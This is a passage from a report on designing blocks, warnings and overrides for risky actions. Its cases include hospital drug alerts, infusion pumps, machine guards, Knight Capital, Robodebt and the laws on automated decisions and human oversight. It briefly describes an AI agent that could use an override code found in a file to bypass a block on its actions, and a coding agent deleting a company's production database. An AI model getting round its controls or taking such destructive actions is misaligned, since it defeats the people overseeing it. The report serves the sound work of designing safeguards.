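A second reviewer would help. If two people split the 100 requests, each reviews 50 and catches 70 per cent of the bad actions among them, so together they stop 6.3. Deny rules with one reviewer do better in this example. If the rules refuse four of the bad actions among the riskiest 50 requests, the reviewer gets the other 46, which include four bad ones, and catches 71.6 per cent of those, or 2.9. The rules and the reviewer together stop 6.9.

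These numbers are invented. A designer can get real ones by planting harmless test requests at different times of day and recording how many the reviewer refuses.

### A near-absolute block on two drugs

Since people miss so much, one option is to block more actions. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a trial of nearly this approach at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The hospitals tried to stop doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients on warfarin are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic.

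The trial began in August 2006 and randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered both drugs, which was the existing practice. In the other group, the ordering software blocked the second drug. A clinician could override the block by phoning the pharmacy, or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians entered that reason for only seven alerts.

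The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57 per cent of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent of the 148 occasions in the control group when an alert would have appeared. Strom and Schinnar describe this as an 88 per cent lower likelihood of reordering, but that figure is a reduction in odds. The share of cases with a reorder was 43 per cent with alerts and 86.5 per cent without, or about half. Some pharmacists' calls may also come after the ten minutes, and this measure would miss their effect.

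The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

The hospitals stopped the trial early because of four patients in the blocked group, out of 52 for whom the alert had fired. One got the antibiotic three days late, one critically ill patient didn't get it as a preventive treatment, and two got their warfarin one and three days late. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board judged the risk serious enough to end the study. The same board had initially questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

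The trial doesn't settle whether the block did more harm than good, because nobody counted the bleeding among patients who received both drugs. It shows that a false block in medicine can do nearly as much harm as a false permit. When that is so, under the threshold rule, a gate should block an action only if the action is fairly certain to be wrong. This gate couldn't establish that, because the right decision depended on how urgently the patient needed both drugs, and the gate could detect only that the patient was on them.

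Strom later said that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. He gave the example of a pregnant woman whose doctor prescribes isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

Another fix, less drastic than removing the block, is to keep a refused order open as a task until someone prescribes an alternative, overrides the refusal or records that the patient needs neither. A pharmacist who got a list of open refusals every few hours would probably have found a patient who had waited three days.

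### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, often combine blocks and warnings. *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety* (Rothschild and Keohane, 2008) gives an example with insulin. A rate of 20 units an hour is unusual, so the pump displays a warning and the nurse must confirm it. A rate of 200 is almost certainly a typing error, so the pump blocks it.

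Soft limits alone did little to reduce serious medication errors in an early test. The pumps in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety* (2005) had no hard limits, and nurses frequently overrode the soft ones. Over 744 heart surgery admissions, the rate of serious medication errors was 2.41 per 100 days of pump use with the warnings on and 2.03 with them off, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nurses also bypassed the pump's drug library, which holds the limits, in a quarter of cases.

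Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, report on a much larger set of records in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026). The records cover 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Overridden | Share of all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Not possible | 68.0% |
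| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 18.9% |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 13.1% |

The last column makes the hard limits look more effective than they are. Souza and colleagues count every hard-limit alert as a correction, but a nurse can respond to one by leaving the dose-checking software and running the pump in its basic mode, so the limit is not a hard constraint on the dose. *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), from the Joint Commission, the US body that accredits hospitals, includes this option in its definition of a hard stop.

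Soft limits look more useful in the records of a Cincinnati newborn intensive care unit. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) found that hard maximums stopped 160 attempted infusions over three years, some at many times the maximum dose. Of the 20 they examined closely, 15 were real discrepancies, and in the other five the nurse had apparently set a high rate to fill the tubing quickly. Nurses overrode 79 per cent of the soft maximum alerts but cancelled or changed the infusion in the remaining 2,093 cases, 13 times the number of hard stops. However, the doses in those cases were usually much closer to normal, and some may have been fine.

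An infusion pump needs both a hard limit, which blocks a dose, and a soft limit, which gives a warning that staff can override. The hard limit belongs at a dose that no patient in that unit could need, and the soft limit at a dose that is unusual but sometimes right. Hospitals can test these limits before using them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a test in which researchers programmed pumps with infusion-rate errors similar to those reported by one newborn unit, such as rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high, to find out which would trigger an alert.

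### Why people defeat machine guards

Factory workers face a harder version of the nurse's choice, because many machines offer no official way to bypass the safeguard. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that Germany's social accident insurance system (DGUV) ran between 2020 and 2022. The 839 respondents, most of them workplace safety specialists, estimated on average that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent where the safeguard was permanently disabled. Permanently disabled safeguards are especially dangerous, because the next person to use the machine may not know about them.

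An earlier study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), drew on about 1,000 experts and 200 machines. It is unclear whether its best-known figure, 37 per cent, refers to stationary machines, as an announcement on the DGUV website says, or to protective devices, as KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) says. A machine can have several protective devices, so the drop from 37 to 27 per cent may not be a real improvement. Both figures rest largely on estimates by people interested enough in the subject to answer a survey.

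The reasons for defeating safeguards are more consistent than the totals. In the newer survey, 63 per cent of respondents named fault-finding as one of the tasks for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52 per cent named setting up and 51 per cent named repair. Technicians doing these tasks often need to watch the machine move, which they can't do if opening the guard stops all movement. According to KANBrief, the cause is that some machines, including fairly new ones, lack a safe way to do such work. A DGUV project summary adds that some maintenance can't begin until someone bypasses a protective device.

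How often people defeat a safeguard also depends on its type. About 45 per cent of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but 15 per cent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

Managers appear to have a large influence on whether safeguards are defeated. Half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, 33 per cent of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and accidents from defeated safeguards were twice as common. Some of this difference may instead come from badly designed machines, which give managers more reason to ignore defeated safeguards.

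If a machine can't be repaired with its guard shut, punishing workers for bypassing the guard won't solve the problem. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* suggests special operating modes for repairs that need the guard open. In one, the machine moves only while the worker holds down a control, and at a quarter of its normal speed. At that speed, a moving part has a sixteenth of its normal kinetic energy.

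### Designing the override

A maintenance mode like that is a designed override. It lifts one precondition, that the guard is shut, and replaces it with other protections. The pump's basic mode is a much worse override because it removes every dose limit.

The Cincinnati unit shows what a better one could do for a pump. In one month, a single patient accounted for 827 alerts on two drugs. Repeated alerts there mostly came from patients who needed unusually high doses, often painkillers and sedatives at the end of life, and the pumps had no way to allow for individual cases. An override for such a patient could work as follows:

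1. The doctor asks for a higher limit on one drug for this patient and states the reason. The nurse who programs the pump can't grant it.
2. A pharmacist checks the request against the patient's notes and approves a new maximum, perhaps three times the usual one. A tenfold typing error still hits the limit.
3. The new limit lasts 24 hours and applies to nothing else.
4. The pump records who asked, who approved, why, and every dose given under the override.
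5. An hour before the end, the pump reminds the nurse. When the time runs out, the normal limits return for any new setting, but the current infusion keeps running.

With daily renewal, two drugs would need at most 62 approvals in a month, instead of 827 alerts. Each approval would also be a deliberate decision, because the person making it wouldn't be trying to silence a pump.

The time limit and automatic return stop a temporary exception from becoming permanent. At Buncefield, a tank ran for nine months without a working high-level switch. If the site had required a new permission each week, someone would have had to sign nearly 40 times to keep it in use. The automatic return needs care too, because an infusion pump that stopped delivering a painkiller the moment an override expired would harm the patient.

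Requiring a second person's approval takes time, and the Pennsylvania trial shows that delay can be risky. In an emergency, a doctor could be allowed to proceed alone if nobody answers within five minutes, as long as a colleague reviews the case that day. The second person also has to check something different from the first, since all three approvers at Citibank had the same misunderstanding.

Stated reasons are useful only if they have consequences. If a box accepts any text, people will type a full stop to get past it. The pneumonia option in the Pennsylvania trial was better because it named a specific valid exception that a pharmacist could later check against the patient's record.

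An AI agent must not have access to the means of overriding a block on its actions. If it can read a file that contains an override code, it can use the code to bypass the block.

### What a high override rate means

A 93 per cent override rate for soft alerts doesn't show whether nurses are ignoring good warnings or the warnings are bad. If only 7 alerts in 100 concern a real error, a nurse who judges every alert correctly will override the other 93.

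Souza and colleagues think that high override rates often reflect expected alerts, such as those for a planned increase in dose, but their data couldn't show whether any given override was right. Melton and colleagues have somewhat better evidence for the same view, since morphine alerts went off at doses only 20 per cent above the soft limit. They also found that overrides rose from 71 to 76 per cent of alerts between 2014 and 2016 with no significant change in the limits, which hints at habituation.

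To find out which it is, someone has to examine a sample of overrides. Suppose 930 of 1,000 alerts were overridden, and a pharmacist checks 100 of those overrides at random and finds none harmful. The limit is probably too tight. But this result only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 per cent of overrides are harmful, and 3 per cent of 930 is about 28 patients. For a dangerous drug, the sample should be larger.

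Calculating the rate separately for each rule and each patient also helps, because otherwise one unusual case can distort a month's figures. The rate has to include people who avoid the gate altogether. In Cincinnati, 13 per cent of infusions ran in basic mode, which could not produce an alert to override. Nurses used that mode partly because the library lacked many of the fluids they were giving.

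*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing with alerts, so a high rate isn't a reason to switch the warnings off.

If nearly all the sampled overrides of a rule are sound, the designer can loosen the rule or add an exception for the reason people keep giving. If many are harmful, the designer should replace the warning with a block or require a second person to approve each override.

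## What the law requires

The law sometimes prevents a designer from loosening a rule or replacing a block with a warning. Some laws require a machine to block certain actions. Others forbid anyone to act on a record until somebody has checked it, or require that a person be able to step in. These laws developed in separate fields, and each covers only certain kinds of system.

| Law | What it demands | Status in early December 2026 |
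|---|---|---|
| US Market Access Rule | Brokers' systems reject orders that break preset limits | In force |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Trading firms check orders before sending them and can cancel all open orders at once | In force |
| US positive train control mandate | Trains brake automatically to prevent certain accidents | In force, and working on all required lines since the end of 2020 |
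| EU Machinery Regulation | Dangerous movement stops when an interlocked guard opens | Applies from 20 January 2027; the current directive has the same rule |
| Korean measures for crypto exchanges | Exchanges compare ledgers with wallets and refuse payouts that don't match the plan | Comparisons running; wider duties still on the way |
| US Computer Matching Act | Agencies verify matched data before cutting a benefit | In force |
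| EU payee verification | Banks warn payers when the name and account don't match | In force in the euro area; other EU countries have until July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | People can oversee high-risk AI systems, which must be accurate and robust | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People can contest important decisions that a machine made alone | In force |

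### Orders that a broker must reject

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that send orders straight to an exchange or let customers do so. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls that prevent two kinds of order "by rejecting" them, so a warning that the trader can dismiss would not satisfy the rule. The first kind is an order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The second is an erroneous order, which the controls should recognise by its price or size, or because it looks like a duplicate.

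The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule requires "appropriate" limits and controls "reasonably designed" to work, but sets no dollar figures. Whether a firm has broken the rule therefore depends on its controls, not on whether it has had a bad trade.

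The first firm the SEC penalised under the rule was Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million. The order that closed the case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to software changes that went back years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left the code in its order router, the program that sends orders to the market. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was full.
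2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician put the new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
4. On 1 August the eighth server received customer orders with that setting on, ran Power Peg, and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

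Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as filled but didn't pass this on to the router. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of others.

Knight did have gates, but they were earlier in the path, before orders reached the router. The SEC faulted it for having no adequate control "immediately prior to" the market, which is the execution boundary. Knight also had a cap on prices there, but the cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and these 212 had. The SEC's own suggestion was to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. For each customer order, the precondition could be:

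*shares traded + shares in open orders + shares in the new order ≤ shares the customer asked for*

If a customer wants 1,000 shares, and the router has bought 600 and has open orders for 300, the gate would allow a new order for 100 and block one for 101.

A capital limit would have worked almost as well. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The final positions totaled $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes, so at a steady rate the account would have passed its limit in the first second.

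Knight relied on people instead. Its monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the positions growing, but the account mixed shares from several sources and they couldn't quickly find the cause. From 8.01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

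Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what the error had already cost it. Since the firm bore most of the damage itself, the penalty can't have added much to its incentive to be careful. The rule is probably valuable because it forces firms to build the controls before they suffer such a loss.

Many firms still apply these controls badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a guide from the body that supervises US brokers, lists recent failings. Some firms set limits too loose for their business, or raised a limit for a day and never lowered it again. Some excluded certain types of order from their price checks, much as Knight did. Others let an exchange set their limits, which breaks the requirement for exclusive control.

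The guide also describes good practices that go further than the rule. Firms should test whether their hard blocks work. If staff can release an order that a softer control has stopped, they should write down why, and a supervisor should check the reasons separately. FINRA also recommends a second source for reference data, such as the previous day's closing price when the live price is missing. At Citigroup in 2022, the software used −1 when it had no live price.

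### Limits and kill functions in Europe

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill function, which lets it "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure" any or all of its open orders at every trading venue. The regulation also requires checks before an order reaches the venue, including limits on price, value, volume and the number of messages. Britain kept its own copy of these rules when it left the EU.

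A kill function can cancel open orders but can't reverse completed trades. Most of Knight's orders became trades almost at once, so cancelling the open ones would have stopped the losses growing but left Knight with whatever it had already bought. Somebody also has to decide to use the kill function. A lesser-known requirement in the same regulation would have suited Knight's error better. Firms must count how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a preset number of runs the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.

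The regulation also lets a firm override its controls and send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override and a designated person must authorise it, which is very different from a trader dismissing hundreds of warnings with one click.

### Trains that brake and machines that stop

In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later Congress passed the Rail Safety Improvement Act, which requires positive train control on most main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. The system must be "designed to prevent" collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, entry into track work zones, and movement through a track switch left in the wrong position.

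A computer on the train receives the speed limits, the signals and the positions of the switches ahead, and works out how much distance the train needs to stop. A freight train travelling at 22 metres a second and slowing by 0.2 metres a second every second needs:

*22² / (2 × 0.2) = 1,210 metres*

A computer warns the train driver to slow down and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't do so in time. If the equipment on board fails mid-journey, federal rules let the train continue under restrictions, including lower speeds, so that it isn't stranded on the line.

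The railways had until the end of 2015 to install positive train control. Congress then gave them until 2018, and up to two more years if they met certain conditions. In May 2015, with the work unfinished, an Amtrak train entered a 50-mile-an-hour curve in Philadelphia at 106 and derailed, killing eight people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system would have prevented the derailment. The regulator announced in December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 miles where it was required.

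The equivalent law for factory machines in the EU is the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Both laws require an interlocked guard to behave like the one on the food mixer. They also require it to fail closed, meaning that the machine must not start, or must stop, if a component of the guard is missing or broken. Both allow a maintenance mode like the one described earlier, for work that needs the guard open.

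The new regulation adds a rule for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their "defined task and movement space". An engineer could enforce this with a gate that blocks any movement the learning software plans outside a fixed boundary.

The AI Act was going to set its own requirements for such machines, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap with the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the general safety rules cover AI in machines, without the AI Act's detailed duties. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, points out that how much protection remains depends on what the Commission writes.

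The same amendments changed the meaning of "safety component", which can make an AI system high-risk. The term now includes any part intended to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. A camera system that stops a robot when someone approaches counts, but AI that only makes the robot faster or easier to use doesn't, unless its failure would endanger someone. A designer who uses an AI model as a gate may therefore have legal duties that would not apply if the gate were a relay.

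### Korea's checks on exchanges

Few laws require anyone to compare a record with the thing it describes. South Korea's Financial Services Commission moved toward requiring this in April 2026, after the exchange Bithumb credited customers with bitcoin it didn't have. Inspectors had spent about a month at the country's five main exchanges, which hold about 70 trillion won for 11 million users. They found that three compared their ledgers with their wallets only once a day, and that none was properly prepared to halt trading if the two didn't match.

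The commission's remedies work at different moments:

- **Before a payout:** the system must automatically refuse a transaction if its unit or quantity differs from the plan. A third party must cross-check what the employee enters, and larger payouts need approval at a higher level.
- **Every five minutes:** the exchange must compare its ledger with its wallets. A large mismatch must trigger an automatic kill switch.
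- **Every month:** outside accountants must verify the holdings, instead of every quarter.

Only the first group prevents a wrong payout. According to 채, the regulator chose the five-minute interval after considering how long the steps take, the load on the computers and what the fastest exchanges were doing, so the figure reflects what was practical rather than how fast the harm spreads.

The inspectors' other findings suggest that the exchanges had few safeguards. Four of the five let a single employee or department head approve payouts. Two kept promotional prizes in the same account as the company's own assets. Three had no risk management standards. The industry already had a voluntary code on internal control, but nobody had properly checked whether the exchanges followed it.

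The commission planned to add the measures to the industry's own rules in April and have the systems running by May. A law on digital assets was to follow. The comparisons were running by October, but late that month 채 still described the wider duties as ones the regulator was going to impose.

### A warning that lets the payment proceed

The EU chose a much weaker measure for ordinary bank transfers. Since 9 October 2025, the Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to check, free of charge, whether the name a payer enters belongs to the account number before the payer authorises the transfer. If the name is nearly right, the bank displays the correct one. If it doesn't match, the bank warns that the money may go to someone else. But the check must not prevent the payer from going ahead.

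Names are an awkward thing to match, because people marry and shops trade under names that differ from the company's. Suppose one payment in 5,000 is going to the wrong account, and the check flags all of those along with 2 per cent of sound payments. The chance that a flagged payment is wrong is then about:

*0.0002 / (0.0002 + 0.02) ≈ 1 per cent*

These figures are invented, but if they are roughly right, a block would stop about 100 sound payments for each wrong one. Blocking a €20 payment on those odds would be absurd. Under the threshold rule, the bank should refuse a €20,000 payment if the delay costs the payer less than about €200. The law treats both payments the same. A bank could reasonably delay large mismatched payments, although EU payments law limits its right to refuse a properly authorised payment.

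Companies that send payments in batches can opt out of the check. This is convenient for payrolls, but it would also help a fraudster who has changed one supplier's details in a company's records.

### Matched data and Australia's Robodebt

US agencies began comparing databases in the 1970s to find people who were claiming benefits they weren't entitled to. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 bars an agency from cutting or stopping someone's benefit because of such a match until the agency has "independently verified" the information and the person has had notice and time to contest it, usually 30 days.

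The act requires the agency to verify a match by confirming, where relevant, how much income was involved, whether the person could actually use it, and when they had it. Running the match again is not enough. An agency's data integrity board can waive verification for some simple records in which it has a high degree of confidence. An agency can also act sooner when public health or safety is at risk.

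Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that looked for overpaid benefits without checking when people had earned their income. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual totals. The scheme divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, unless the person could prove otherwise.

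Suppose a student has no work for 13 fortnights and claims a benefit, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the scheme would calculate that she had received too much:

*13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $5,525*

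She owes nothing. The benefit rules here are simplified, but the mistake is the real one. Averaging works for people whose pay is the same all year, but the pay of many people who need benefits for part of a year varies.

Before Robodebt, staff normally checked with the employer when the records disagreed. Robodebt left the checking to recipients, who might need payslips from years before. Those who didn't reply could receive a debt based on their average income alone. In November 2019 the government conceded that such a debt was not lawful, in a court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato. It had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 430,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and heard from families who linked it to suicides. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a settlement, and in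 September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A gate could have required an income figure for each fortnight, from a payslip or an employer, before the system raised a debt. The American act comes close to requiring the same check. Australia's data-matching guidelines were voluntary for this kind of match. Its social security law required fortnightly income figures, so the scheme was unlawful from the start, but the software did not enforce that law, and a court took more than four years to do so.

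### Human review in the AI Act and the GDPR

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 15 requires the system itself to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings. Backup plans are one way to achieve this resilience.

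Neither article requires a person to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though a country can drop this rule for police and border work if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The amendments postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready, so companies had no agreed way to show that they complied. The dates are now:

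| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 15 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
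| Machinery | Through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |

Cooley, a law firm, lists 2030 as the new deadline for public authorities' systems in general. But that deadline appears in the article on systems already on the market, so new systems have to meet the earlier dates. Under the generous exemption for older systems, a company that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without meeting the new requirements.

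Article 14 doesn't cover many of the systems in the preceding sections. A coding agent that deletes a company's database isn't high-risk merely because the result is expensive. Robodebt probably wouldn't have been covered either, because the act applies to systems that infer how to produce their output, and Robodebt used a fixed calculation that divided annual income by 26.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards. In November 2025, the Commission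 proposed rewording the article, in a separate bill from the AI amendments.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since a company can add an employee who approves everything. European data protection authorities have said that a token review doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it.

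Article 22 matters to anyone building a gate because a refusal can also be a decision. If a gate automatically turns down a loan application, the law may require a route to a person who can override the refusal.

### Green's criticism and the replies

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and government, argued that duties like these can do more harm than good. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared what they expected of people with the evidence on how people perform. His argument runs as follows:

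1. People are poor at correcting algorithms. They often accept wrong advice and reject right advice.
2. The policies assume the opposite, so an agency can make a faulty system acceptable by putting a person beside it.
3. When the system does harm, the person takes the blame, and those who chose or sold the system avoid it.

If Green is right, an oversight duty can be worse than none, because without it the agency might have had to reject the system. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that people can oversee it as planned. He also proposed that the public should then be able to review that evidence and reject the algorithm.

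In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price replied in effect that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also explain a decision, treat the applicant with respect, slow down a process that moves too fast, or take over in an emergency. The scholars agreed that many laws fail because they don't specify which of these jobs the person has, and so don't provide the time, training or authority to do it. These other jobs are a good reason to keep people in a benefits office, but they don't help much with false permits, because explaining a wrong decision or treating the applicant with respect doesn't block the decision.

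Johann Laux, another legal scholar, accepted in 2023 that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposed designing institutions around distrust of them. His ideas include giving overseers limited terms, having several people decide together, and requiring them to give reasons. Some of these should help, although Citibank's three approvers all made the same mistake.

The experiments on reviewers support a narrower version of Green's claim. Reviewers' performance depends heavily on the conditions, and in one trial better prompts cut the share of bad requests they approved from 55 to 24 per cent. So people can sometimes oversee a system usefully, but legislators can't assume that they will. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't require anyone to measure it, although Article 15 makes companies declare the accuracy of the AI system itself. Requiring agencies to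 plant known bad cases and publish how many the reviewers caught would answer much of Green's objection at a modest cost.

His argument is weaker as a case for full automation, and he didn't intend it as one. Robodebt did harm partly because it removed staff who used to phone employers. Those staff provided a second source of information, and an official who only approved the averaged figure on a screen would not have replaced it.

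### Who is liable

When a gate is missing, the company that should have built it is usually liable, sometimes before anyone is hurt. Knight's offence was its lack of controls, rather than the loss that revealed it. Under the AI Act, a company that breaches its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms.

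People who suffer harm can also sue the manufacturer. A new EU product liability directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Someone who suffers injury, property damage or loss of personal data must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption would clearly apply to a machine sold without the required interlock.

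The directive protects individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes. A person whose family photographs an AI agent deletes may therefore have a claim, while a company such as PocketOS, which lost its production database for two days, would have to rely on its contracts, which usually limit what a software supplier has to pay. The EU dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so national law governs most other cases. An operator can't expect to shift the blame to the AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice on fares and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

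If someone has disabled the gate, several parties can be held responsible. At Buncefield, where a missing padlock left the high-level switch useless, a court in 2010 ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The companies that ran the site had to pay most of it. The switch's manufacturer and the contractor that installed it were also found guilty, but were fined only £1,000 each. An employer that tolerates a bypassed guard on a factory machine will normally be liable to an injured worker. The manufacturer may share the blame, because EU law requires that guards not be easy to bypass.

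Sometimes the person supervising an automated system bears the legal consequences when it fails. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and relied on an employee in the driver's seat to intervene. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case is very close to what Green described, and it happened because Uber had replaced a working gate, the automatic braking, with a person.

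Having working controls is only a partial defence if they can still let a wrong action through. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of its mistaken order in 2022, but British regulators still fined the firm about £62 million because the rest of its controls were inadequate. For payee verification, the law sets in advance who bears the loss. A bank that fails to make the check must refund a payment that is misdirected as a result. If the bank gave the warning and the customer went ahead, the customer generally bears the loss.

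False blocks are much less likely to lead to a penalty than failures to block. The air traffic company NATS faced only a small penalty for its 2023 failure, and a hospital whose software delays a drug is liable only if a patient can show that the delay was negligent and caused harm. Bithumb paid compensation for a payout that its system should have refused, but customers whose trades an exchange halts by mistake may find it harder to recover anything, so Korea's regulator has reason to set the kill switch's threshold carefully.
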